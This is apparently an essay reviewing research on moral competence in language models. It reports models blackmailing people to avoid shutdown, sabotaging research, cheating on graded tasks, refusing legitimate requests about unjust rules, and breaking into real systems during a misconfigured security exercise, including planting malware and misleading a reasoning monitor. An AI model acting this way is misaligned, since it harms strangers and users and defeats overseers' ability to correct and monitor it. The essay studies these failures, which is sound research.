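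Some security researchers hope to make AI safe with external controls, such as a second program that reads a model's answers and blocks the bad ones. Lazar replies that the second program then needs moral competence. To decide whether to block an answer about fatal doses, a pharmacy's filter has to distinguish a frightened mother from a customer who is thinking of suicide. This seems right about filters against harm in general, but a filter against one well-defined thing, such as a recipe for nerve gas, needs much less judgement.

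Lazar thinks that even people who only want to prevent human extinction should care about moral competence in machines. It takes little ethics to see that killing everyone is bad, but a machine may face choices in which every option carries some small risk of catastrophe. It then has to weigh tiny chances of enormous harm against likely but ordinary harms. Moral philosophers find these problems among the hardest in their field.

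### How a language model learns about morality

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Suppose one of the texts is a story in which a woman promises to feed her neighbour's dog but goes away for the weekend instead. The model can better predict what the neighbour says on Monday if it registers that she broke a promise, that the dog went hungry and that people resent this sort of thing. The training text contains a vast number of such stories, along with court judgments, advice columns and philosophy. A model that gets good at prediction therefore learns a lot about what people count as a reason for what, in nearly every area of life.

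Nobody labels the moral passages in the training text or sets aside part of the model for them. The model stores what it learns about promises across the same parameters as what it learns about dogs and grammar, so it has no separate moral module. In this, language models resemble humans, whose morality Stenseke describes as drawing on general cognition. MedEthEx, by contrast, learned one rule for one dilemma from four cases. Language models are broader, but nobody can read and check a language model's rule the way anyone can with MedEthEx.

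After this first stage, a model can continue a bigot's speech as easily as a judge's opinion. Lazar finds it puzzling that models learn good moral reasoning from text that contains so much bad reasoning. Part of the answer is presumably that they learn both. He favours the theory that the model at this stage is a mixture of billions of possible characters, and that further training makes one of them dominant.

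This further training, called post-training, usually starts with examples of good responses to instructions. People then compare pairs of answers, and the developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten version. The model also judges which of two answers fits a principle better, which replaces many of the human comparisons. The method works only if the model already understands a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" well enough to apply it, so it relies on moral knowledge from the first stage.

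Anthropic has since replaced its early constitution, which Lazar calls eclectic and a bit silly, with a long document that is now the basis for the behaviour of its model, Claude. Lazar suspects that this approach is part of the reason people could trust Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, with such a wide range of work, but Claude's general ability could explain the agent's success just as well.

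Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, suggest that a language model learns most of its moral concepts by predicting text, then learns in post-training which considerations to select and how to organise them in an answer. If that is right, a model can have learned much more about ethics than its answers show.

### Comparisons with human advisers

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to judge moral reasoning from GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, without telling them where it came from. The raters thought it was better than the reasoning of philosophy undergraduates.

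Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4 with a much stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They took twenty dilemmas from "The Ethicist", his New York Times advice column. All twenty appeared after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have memorised his replies. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of his replies as a style example, so that raters would not simply be choosing between writing styles. The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 17 experts, including academics and clergy.

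Some raters scored single pieces of advice for usefulness, and their scores for Appiah and GPT-4 did not differ significantly. Others saw both pieces and picked GPT-4's as the more useful in 57 per cent of cases overall. The figure was 59.6 per cent among online participants, 55.5 per cent among experts and 51.3 per cent among business students, though the preferences among experts and students could easily be due to chance.

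This is fairly good evidence for Lazar's claim about the median human, at least for the kind of problem people send to newspapers. Few people could match Appiah's advice, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. But the raters judged only whether the advice seemed useful, which does not show that it was consistent. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* found that an early version of ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one life to save five when only the wording of the question changed, and that its advice still influenced people.

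Labels influence people too. In a second experiment by Meincke and colleagues, with 642 participants, people favoured a human adviser in 72.6 per cent of choices when they had not seen any advice. When they read both pieces of advice, they favoured Appiah in 53.2 per cent of choices if they knew who had written each piece and 46.3 per cent if they didn't.

### Whether models notice what matters

Lazar's research group tries to assess moral reasoning in more detail than overall impressions allow by dividing it into steps. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues asked six language models and a group of lay people to pick out the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, say why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and identify any further information they would need. Other people then compared the answers in pairs without knowing which came from models.

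The researchers turned these comparisons into a score β for each model, with the lay people's score fixed at 0. The chance that a rater prefers a model's answer to a lay person's is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^−β).

The first experiment used twelve cases from published research and 590 raters. None of the models did significantly worse than the lay people on any step, and four did better at picking out the relevant features. The best of these, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 0.33, which means a rater would prefer its answer about 58 per cent of the time.

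However, the models might have seen the published cases in training, and those cases contained almost no irrelevant detail. Someone who finds an injured person in the street has to notice the injury and ignore the weather and the shop signs, but a typical test case leaves out such details. For the second experiment, the researchers prepared twelve new cases with plenty of irrelevant detail and little morally loaded language, and added answers from professional philosophers. Three of the six models now did worse than lay people at picking out the relevant features. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a score of −0.35, or about a 41 per cent chance of beating a lay person. The other three models did about as well as lay people.

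The philosophers did no better than lay people on any step. A philosophy degree may not help with everyday cases, or ordinary raters may not recognise a better analysis. The second possibility would weaken every test of this kind, including those that favour the models. The researchers had also picked the best human answer to each case, which made the comparison harder for the models.

In his essay, Lazar writes that models beat humans, including philosophers, at identifying morally relevant features in written cases. *Discerning What Matters* doesn't support this. Its first experiment included no philosophers, and in the second no model was significantly better than the lay people.

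Newer models seem to cope much better with irrelevant detail. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 1,000 cases. The cases combine moral themes such as harm, fairness and loyalty with four social settings, from close relationships to the treatment of outsiders. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, then did so again after the researchers added irrelevant details, an unrelated emotional story or an unrelated chat. If the additions don't matter morally, a competent model should give much the same list.

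To compare two lists, a program represents the meaning of each feature as a long list of numbers, called a vector. The similarity of two features is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, with a maximum of 1. If the first list has features a₁ to aₙ and the second has features b₁ to bₘ, the program finds the best match for each a and averages the results:

S = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ).

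Lists for unrelated cases had an average similarity of 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. Lists for the same case with and without distractions averaged 0.80 to 0.86. For a much weaker model, with half a billion parameters, the similarity of same-case lists often fell to about the level of unrelated cases, so the test can detect failure.

This is an improvement on the 2025 results, but the test is lenient. Suppose a distraction makes a model overlook one feature out of ten, and the best remaining match for that feature is no closer than a feature of an unrelated case. The average then falls by only two or three hundredths, even if the missing feature should have decided the case. Kilov and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could get a perfect score by giving the same vague list every time. They rely on earlier studies for evidence that the original lists are any good.

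Identifying the right features doesn't guarantee a stable verdict either. Zhu and Lazar cite an experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional stories shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. Kilov's group took its emotional stories from that experiment. A model might therefore list the same considerations with and without a sad story but reach a different verdict.

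### Scoring answers when reasonable people disagree

A mathematics test can use an answer key, but it is much less clear what a test of ethics should use. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveys 69 studies of moral competence in language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, often the judgement of paid online workers. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most moral questions of any complexity, so most of these questions have no reference answer.

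Taking a majority vote doesn't solve the problem, because a majority can contradict itself. Suppose three nurses agree that the ward robot should call a patient's daughter if, and only if, he is confused and the tablet he missed makes his situation dangerous. The first nurse thinks both are true. The second thinks he is confused but not in danger, and the third thinks he is in danger but not confused. A majority then thinks he is confused and a majority thinks he is in danger, but a majority also thinks the robot shouldn't call. A machine that agreed with the majority on every question would accept the rule and both conditions but reject the conclusion that it should call.

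Relying on experts is also a problem when they disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* observes that medical ethicists disagree about particular cases, general principles and even whole ethical frameworks. MedEthEx could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it predicted what one ethicist would say.

Snoswell and colleagues propose testing for reasonableness instead. A reasonable agent must reach well-argued verdicts within an acceptable range, treat similar cases alike, and make only understandable mistakes. This is roughly what people in a diverse society expect of one another. But somebody still has to set the acceptable range, and in many past societies it would have included slavery. Lazar worries instead that the standard may be too low for very powerful machines. A thoroughly selfish libertarian can count as reasonable, and most people can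 live with such a neighbour, but a superintelligence with the same outlook would be much harder to live with. Even so, he would rather have powerful AI act only on reasons that nobody under its power could reasonably reject than build one demanding moral ideal into it.

*MoReBench* scores answers on their reasoning, so an answer can score well whichever conclusion it reaches. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something very harmful to include, to +3, for something essential. To check that the scoring did not favor particular conclusions, the researchers had experts write good analyses with opposite conclusions for thirty dilemmas. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, and the difference was not significant.

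Models' scores on this test looked rather poor. Zhu and Lazar argue that this is because the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers listed everything that a good answer might mention, whereas the models each wrote a single answer, and a good answer doesn't mention everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write their own lists of criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, as the philosophers had, and used the automated judge from *MoReBench* to check how much of the philosophers' lists they covered.

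| Model | Share of the philosophers' list covered by the model's own list (%) | Score for an ordinary answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The last four models are small and old, yet their lists are about as complete as those of the leading models. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge and that models differ in how they use it, which fits their view of the two stages of training. But the result also suggests that listing considerations is easy. A longer list is more likely to include what a philosopher thought of, and a model can list everything that might matter without being able to identify which consideration should decide the case.

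Models also listed many points that the philosophers had left out. In 100 dilemmas, eleven models produced 5,748 such points, while the philosophers' lists contained 2,542 that the models had missed. However, the largest group of the models' additions, 2,559, concerned practical wisdom and framing, such as presenting a dilemma in a balanced way or suggesting steps to take. The two sides were about equal on consequences, harms and benefits, and the philosophers more often mentioned general duties and rights. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of the models' additions may not be moral considerations.

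Zhu and Lazar also found that many of the philosophers' criteria were too demanding by the benchmark's own rules. Some combined several points, and others required one line of argument. They had GPT-5.4 look for criteria that were too specific and propose new wording. A second model reviewed the changes, which affected 44 per cent of the criteria. The average score of thirteen models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

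This greatly weakens *MoReBench* as evidence that models reason badly about ethics, but it does less to show that they reason well, since looser criteria are easier to meet. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, which has only four billion parameters, scored 89.0, while the best model scored 91.8. Because such a small model does nearly as well as the best, the test can show that models have reached a basic standard, but it gives little indication of how far they exceed it.

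The original scores were also hard to interpret because nobody knew how well a person would do. The experts' own good analyses scored 0.53 and 0.55, which suggests that even a careful human answer falls well short of full marks. A model's rank can also depend on whether the judge reads its thinking or its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst at logical moral reasoning when the judge read its thinking, though commercial models usually show only a summary of their thinking. It came first of thirteen in Zhu and Lazar's analysis of its answers, even before the rewriting.

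This evidence leaves open how well models handle moral diversity. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' judgments of real dilemmas with people's and found that they matched when most people agreed. When people were divided, the models failed to capture the range of opinion and relied on a narrower set of values. In a separate part of *MoReBench*, models had to reason within a given ethical theory. On average they met about 65 per cent of the criteria for Kant's ethics and for Bentham's utilitarianism, but 58 per cent for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57 per cent for David Gauthier's theory of morality as a bargain between self-interested people. All of these theories are Western, so even perfect scores would be little evidence that models can reason within Confucian or Islamic ethics.

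### Imitation and understanding

Sceptics can accept nearly all of these results and still suspect, like Haas and colleagues, that models only imitate moral reasoning. Joshua May, a philosopher and one of Haas's co-authors, explained to UAB Reporter (2026) that ordinary tests can't rule this out because language models have essentially memorised the internet, including the standard moral dilemmas and what people have written about them. A model may therefore give good answers without understanding them, like a student who has seen the exam and its answers beforehand.

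Models also behave in ways that would be odd in someone who understood morality. Haas and colleagues describe models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether the format was multiple-choice or short-answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* adds that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives, so it is unclear whether it has a position of its own. A model can also write a persuasive justification for either side of a dispute. Snoswell and colleagues found that none of the 69 studies they examined had checked whether a model's stated reasons were the real basis of its verdict. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* argues that agents built on language models lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment.

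A general-purpose moral agent has to judge unfamiliar cases. If models have already seen the questions, change their answers when the format changes, and can argue for any position, a good explanation from one of them is weak evidence that it would judge such cases well.

Memorisation does not explain all of the evidence, because GPT-4 could not have memorised Appiah's replies and people still liked its advice as much as his. Humans are inconsistent too. Many people would divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone in front of it to save the five. The two versions of GPT-3.5 tested in *A moral Turing test* showed the same effect. A sceptic can reply that the models were imitating a human habit, but few people think the habit shows that humans have no moral understanding.

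Formosa and Ryan's general-purpose moral agent has to judge and act well, but it need not be conscious. An imitation of moral reasoning that worked in almost any situation, including new ones, would meet the requirement to judge well, though not necessarily to act well. Researchers can test whether an imitation works that widely.

Haas and colleagues propose such tests, using new and deliberately strange cases whose details researchers can vary one at a time. Some changes should affect the answer. For example, lying to your wife is usually wrong, but usually fine if you are planning her surprise party. Other changes should make no difference, such as whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. A good test needs both kinds of change, because a model that gives the same answer to everything would pass a test that used only the second kind. The 2026 test by Kilov's group used only changes that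 should make no difference.

Tests also need to move beyond short written cases, which leave out much of the difficulty of noticing what matters. Zhu and Lazar cite EgoNormia, a study in which models did far worse than people at judging what to do in scenes filmed from a first-person view. Lazar thinks many of its multiple-choice questions had no clear right answer. His group has labelled 190 video clips for its own test but has no human results to compare with the models', and he makes no firm claim about how well models reason from video.

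May doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. Lazar is increasingly confident that current systems have what he calls local analytical competence, the ability to reason well about one case at a time. He doesn't claim they have global competence, which requires judgements about many cases to fit together. He considers this coherence the most important remaining goal, partly because it would answer the complaint that models can argue for anything. If a model's judgements fit together, its reasons in one case give some indication of how it will judge the next.

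His group has tried to measure coherence with what it calls ladders. A ladder is a set of seven statements in which one important feature grows step by step. One might run from saving one acre of forest to saving a million. The models themselves agreed with the intended order about 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then made each model choose between every step and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times over. With 100 ladders, that comes to 420,000 choices per model. If a model prefers saving more forest, then saving a million acres should beat any given alternative at least as often as saving one acre does. In other words, if wₖ is how often step k wins against a particular alternative, a coherent model should have

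w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ … ≤ w₇.

The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent for coherence. GLM 4.5 Base, which had no post-training, scored 10 per cent, so post-training seems to make a very large difference. Lazar had expected the best models to do better. With only 20 choices per comparison, a win rate can easily drop ten percentage points by chance, so some of their apparent incoherence may be noise. If most of it is real, though, a model may have learned that a million acres are better than one and still sometimes choose as if they weren't.

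## Does moral competence carry over to new situations and into action?

Most tests of language models' morality ask for a judgement about a written case. A general-purpose moral agent also has to act on its judgements, often in situations unlike any it learned from. Whether machines can do this is the main empirical question dividing the views described so far. Developers can train a model on only a tiny share of the situations it will meet. If good conduct learned in a few situations carries over to the others, artificial general morality is a realistic aim even if nobody can write a rulebook for it. Otherwise, developers have to teach every area separately, and it makes more sense to build a machine for a single setting, such as a hospital ward, and use it only there.

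Good conduct can fail to carry over to a new situation in two ways. A machine may judge the situation badly, or it may judge well but not act on its judgement. The agent that analysed the nurse's letter flawlessly and still ranked her last failed in the second way.

To find out whether moral competence carries over, researchers have to train a model in one kind of situation and test it in another. Success is the strongest evidence when the two situations are very different. A robot that handles an application well after screening a thousand others has shown nothing about how it would behave on a hospital ward. If the situations are similar, failure is more informative, because a model that misbehaves after a slight change has hardly learned what it was taught.

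### Training models to behave well

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes acted very unethically in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model reading an organisation's email finds that a man called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a typical piece of reasoning. The model correctly noted that using the affair might count as blackmail, but called this an ethical grey area. It went ahead because it gave more weight to a much weaker consideration, its instructions to serve American interests.

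Kutasov's team blames a gap in training. Nearly all the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations with a user, but in the dilemmas the model acted by itself, sending emails and using other software. What it had learned about behaving well in conversation did not carry over to action. The researchers think that a model in this position reverts to what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about sinister machines.

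The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas, so the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 about 10,000 examples in which an AI with a strong goal passed up an unethical way of reaching it. They then measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. They also tried examples with better reasoning and examples of an entirely different kind.

| Extra training | Average rate of misconduct (%) |
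|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 15 |
| An AI resists similar temptations and reasons about its values | about 3 |
| The same, with about three times as much text | about 1 |
| An AI gives good advice to people who face dilemmas | close to 0 |

Training on the advice examples worked best, although they resembled the tests least. In each example, a person could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the model helped them think it through. The model faced no such dilemma itself and had no tools. The advice examples matched the best result from the lookalike dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text. Training the model to advise other people therefore also improved how it acted in its own dilemmas.

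The content of the advice mattered a great deal. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution Anthropic wrote for it. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent.

A model with a low score on three tests could still misbehave in other ways, so the researchers also ran automated audits for many other kinds of misconduct. Training on lookalike dilemmas did not improve results on the audits, and the model that had learned from advice did best overall. Anthropic's released models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on lookalike dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

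Even training material with no examples of the model's own conduct helped. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and made-up stories in which AIs behave admirably reduced its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefit persisted through later rounds of training.

These results are some of the best evidence that general morality is a realistic aim, but they are limited in an important way because blackmail, sabotage and framing are obvious wrongs. A model could avoid all of them through a general habit of never doing anything drastic to the people in charge. That habit would carry over very widely, but it wouldn't help the model decide what to do about the nurse who reports expired drugs. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their tests cover a finite set of failures and can't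 rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

Teaching the reasons for good conduct seems to help other models as well. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes work by Chloe Li and colleagues, who had models read explanations of their intended values before learning from examples. In one experiment, they trained two copies of a model on the same examples of cheese preferences. One copy had first read that the preferences expressed pro-American values, and the other that they were about affordability. The first became more pro-American on policy, while the second came to favour accessible art and fashion. Since the examples were the same, the difference must have come from the explanations.

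Li's team then tested agents that were about to be shut down and could prevent it by blackmail or spying. Reading the explanations first cut one model's rate of misconduct from 54 to 7 per cent. Explaining the values behind rules worked better than giving rules alone, which models tended to reinterpret in their own favour. For example, a model might treat its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action it had to prevent under its rules. Arvan worried about this kind of loose interpretation. Concrete guidance also worked better than general principles such as "behave like an ethical human".

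OpenAI tested more directly whether good conduct spreads between areas of life. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the company rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for human well-being in realistic conversations about medicine, law, teaching and other work. The model improved on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks, whereas about half would have improved by chance if the training had had no effect. More importantly, training on health conversations alone improved results on deception and cheating for rewards, and training without any health or science conversations improved results on health.

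That counts against the idea that engineers must teach good conduct one domain at a time. However, honesty requires much the same behaviour on a ward and in a personnel office. The harder part of the care robot's move was recognising that a heart condition was now a private matter, and a model can be honest in every domain without being able to recognise such changes. To test for this ability, researchers would have to train a model in one domain and see whether it adjusts in another where the same fact has a different moral significance.

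Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found a more modest kind of carry-over. They had AI agents look for ways to train away ten failings, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on larger models. This shows that training a model to be honest can also make it honest in new situations, a result that even supporters of narrow systems could welcome. It provides little evidence about whether the same training makes a model kinder.

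Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic who studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He sees many such attempts and is assessing them overall, while Kutasov's paper presents the techniques that worked surprisingly well after many variations were tried. Both can be right, because most of the lookalike examples that showed only good behaviour had very little effect, and a developer who had stopped there would have agreed with Lindsey. Good conduct can therefore spread to new situations, but developers can't assume that it will, and they don't fully understand why some lessons spread and others don't.

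### Training that makes models worse

Training a model to behave badly in one way can make it behave badly in others. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write computer code with hidden security flaws. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts, the model then advised a bored user to take random expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

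In the experiment, training a model on bad code also affected its medical advice, which is good evidence that some of a model's dispositions carry across domains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, was among those who speculated that this was good news, because if a little bad training can make a model bad in general, perhaps a little good training can have the opposite effect.

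But it is much easier for a model to be bad in general than good in general, because being good requires getting the details right. A model can be bad by giving whatever answer would horrify most people, which takes no judgement about hard cases. It is also a little worrying that models turn bad so easily, since a character that some faulty code can overturn is hardly settled. OpenAI's training may help. The Decoder reports that it made the model harder to corrupt, both by hostile instructions and by further training on harmful material.

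What spreads may not be specifically moral, either. In a follow-up, some of the same researchers taught a model to use nineteenth-century names for birds. It began to answer other questions like a person of that period, and asserted that a woman's proper place is in the home. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a possible explanation for both results. It resembles the theory Lazar favours, in which further training makes one of a model's many possible characters dominant. Each training example is then evidence about who that character is. Hiding flaws in a customer's code suggests a malicious character, and calling the American pipit a brown titlark suggests one who lived long ago. If this is right, a model can have something like a general character, which includes its morality as well as its vocabulary.

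The reason for an action also affects what a model learns from it. When the user explained that the flawed code was for a cybersecurity class, the model learned to write it without becoming nasty in other contexts. People likewise distinguish a toxicologist from a poisoner. This is weak evidence that models respond to the moral meaning of conduct as well as its surface features.

Even so, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misconduct as broad but uneven, with some questions producing far worse answers than others. They could predict part of this unevenness from the model's internal activity as it read each question before the bad training. They also found that the bad training changed this activity in similar ways for questions like those in the training data and for unrelated ones. These findings suggest a shared disposition that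 is stronger on some questions than on others.

In August 2026 Anthropic researchers led by Richard Qi reported a case in which bad conduct spread much less. They deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst exercises they could find, including many that rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten, the resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated and hacked on graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary version. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and wouldn't try to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do both when they told it that someone would grade its answer and made the grader clearly visible.

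This result counts against the domain view, even though the bad habits did not spread to everything, because the boundary did not follow any domain that an engineer would choose. A hospital can keep a robot out of the personnel office, but it can't easily keep it away from anything that resembles an exam, since a ward has plenty of inspections and performance reviews. The result also counts against a general moral disposition, because an agent with one would not help a terrorist for the sake of a grade.

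### Unjust rules

A model should apply what it has learned about good conduct to morally similar cases but not to others. For example, one that has learned to refuse help with fraud should also refuse help with a new type of fraud, but it shouldn't refuse everything that involves breaking a rule.

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether models refuse only when they should. In each of their 1,290 cases, a user asks for help getting round a rule. Most of the rules do not deserve obedience, because the authority behind the rule is illegitimate, the rule itself is unjust or absurd, someone is applying it unfairly, or the user has a compelling reason for an exception. In one case, a journalist wants to evade an authoritarian government's censors. Other cases involve rules set by employers, landlords, schools and clubs. A smaller group of cases involves fair rules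 from proper authorities, which a competent model should not help anyone break.

A language model wrote the cases, and automated checks rejected any in which a reasonable person could defend the supposedly bad rule. The checks also removed requests that gave a model another reason to refuse, such as a plan that required forgery. The researchers gave the cases to 18 model versions from seven families, and another model classified the answers without being told which model had written them.

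The models refused 75.4 per cent of the requests about rules that didn't deserve obedience, yet they engaged with the reason that undermined the rule in 57.5 per cent of cases. Even if all the helpful answers (24.6 per cent) engaged with that reason, at least about a third of all answers must have engaged with it and still refused (57.5 − 24.6 = 32.9). Pattison's team concludes that models' refusals are largely detached from their ability to reason about whether a rule is legitimate.

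The models have only one side of each story and can't check it, and a company whose model talks to millions of people may reasonably want it to be cautious. An angry tenant's account alone doesn't show whether the landlord is discriminatory or fair. This uncertainty would excuse some refusals, but it is less convincing as a reason when the rule comes from a club or a housing association and little harm would follow if the story were false. A cautious adviser could also help the tenant and mention the risk of being wrong about the facts.

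If the refusals are mistakes, they come from faulty generalisation. Pattison and colleagues cite a study of 32 leading models in which safer models also tended to refuse harmless requests more often, with a correlation of 0.89. Developers taught the models to refuse dangerous requests, and the models came to refuse harmless ones that look similar. Graff predicted that machines would extend moral examples in the wrong way. Here, the models often describe the difference between the two kinds of request correctly but don't act on it.

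*Blind Refusal* also helps to interpret the training experiments. A model with a strong tendency to respect rules and overseers would do extremely well on the blackmail test and poorly on this one. A model that passed both would have a much better claim to general moral competence, because no simple habit of obeying or disobeying would be enough. Every case in the study is a written request, and the model helps only by giving advice, so the study can't show whether a model that advises the journalist would break an unjust rule itself, or whether anyone should want it to.

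### Names, graders and audiences

A model's conduct should also stay the same when only morally irrelevant details change. Models often change their judgements in response to such details, for example a sad story or a different question format, and their actions can be just as unstable.

For example, Kutasov's team gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research and varied only the AI's name, which has no bearing on whether sabotage is acceptable. The model sabotaged the research much less often when the AI was called Claude than when it had another name, though the rate was still quite high. This result makes sense if training had attached good conduct to a particular character and the model did not always take itself to be that character. Even after later training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

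It is hard for a model to be sure whether a situation is real or a test in which nobody gets hurt, and developers want to know how it will behave when it matters. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that researchers have to rely on a limited set of tests because they can't put a model in every possible environment. OpenAI found that models which often reason about what they are expected to do in a test respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect models that notice a test to behave better in it. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests can help to compare models. But the rate of misconduct in a test isn't a reliable estimate of the rate in ordinary work.

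Such inconsistency is fairly strong, though not necessarily conclusive, evidence against a general moral capacity. People also behave differently when someone is watching, and few would conclude from this that they have no morals. The strength of the evidence depends largely on how much the behaviour changes and how serious the wrong is. Consistency is weaker evidence for a general moral capacity, because a system that refuses every request is also consistent.

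### Attacks on real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises, without the usual safeguards, in which they had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because someone had set up the exercises wrongly.

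Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It uploaded malicious software to a public library from which programmers install code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

If this was an honest error, the model made what *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* calls an instrumental mistake, and the incident is weak evidence about its morals. Anthropic took roughly this view in July and later abandoned it. When its researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence, one piece at a time and without the task history, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. When the researchers reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model admitted more often that it might do harm, but it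 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic calls the first fault biased reasoning and the second recklessness.

Continuing made sense only if the value of finishing the exercise exceeded the harm to strangers if the target was real, weighted by the probability that it was. Finishing an exercise is worth very little, so even a small chance of breaking into a real company was reason enough for Mythos 5 to stop and ask, without first settling whether the target was real. Instead, it noted more than once that its next step would work whether the target was real or simulated.

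This complicates the argument that morality depends on general knowledge, which might suggest that a more intelligent machine would behave better. Mythos 5 was intelligent enough to recognise the facts, as its separate copies did, but its pursuit of the task seems to have distorted how it interpreted them. Similarly, a man who needs to sell his car may persuade himself that the noise in the brakes is nothing. Better understanding can't be relied on to improve conduct if wanting to succeed biases how one interprets the evidence.

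The other models behaved somewhat better. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it had permission because the company shared a name with the fictional target. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so it responded to at least one moral consideration. An unreleased research model at first concluded that it had access to a replica of the entire internet, and stopped at once when it realised its mistake. But it continued the attack in most reruns, so a single good decision is weak evidence of a model's disposition.

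Anthropic mentions an even plainer gap between judgement and action. Claude Fable 5 had described price-fixing as unethical and would probably have passed a written test of business ethics, but it later found excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business.

Stated reasons can also mislead other machines. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and looks for recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. Lindsey adds that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes written reasoning a poorer guide to why a model acted.

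The incidents show that serious failures can happen outside fiction, during tasks that last ten hours or more, but not how common such failures are. Anthropic searched about 481 million records, mostly from tests and training, and found no others as bad. It thinks this behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to attack anything. In a re-creation of one exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. The newer models always wrote first that the situation was simulated, which was true this time, so it is hard to know what they would do if it were real.

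Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test that the training hadn't used, another sign that good conduct can carry over to new situations. But its checks before release had not revealed anything this serious. They had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and offered no permissible way to succeed.

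## Can artificial general morality be discussed before AGI exists?

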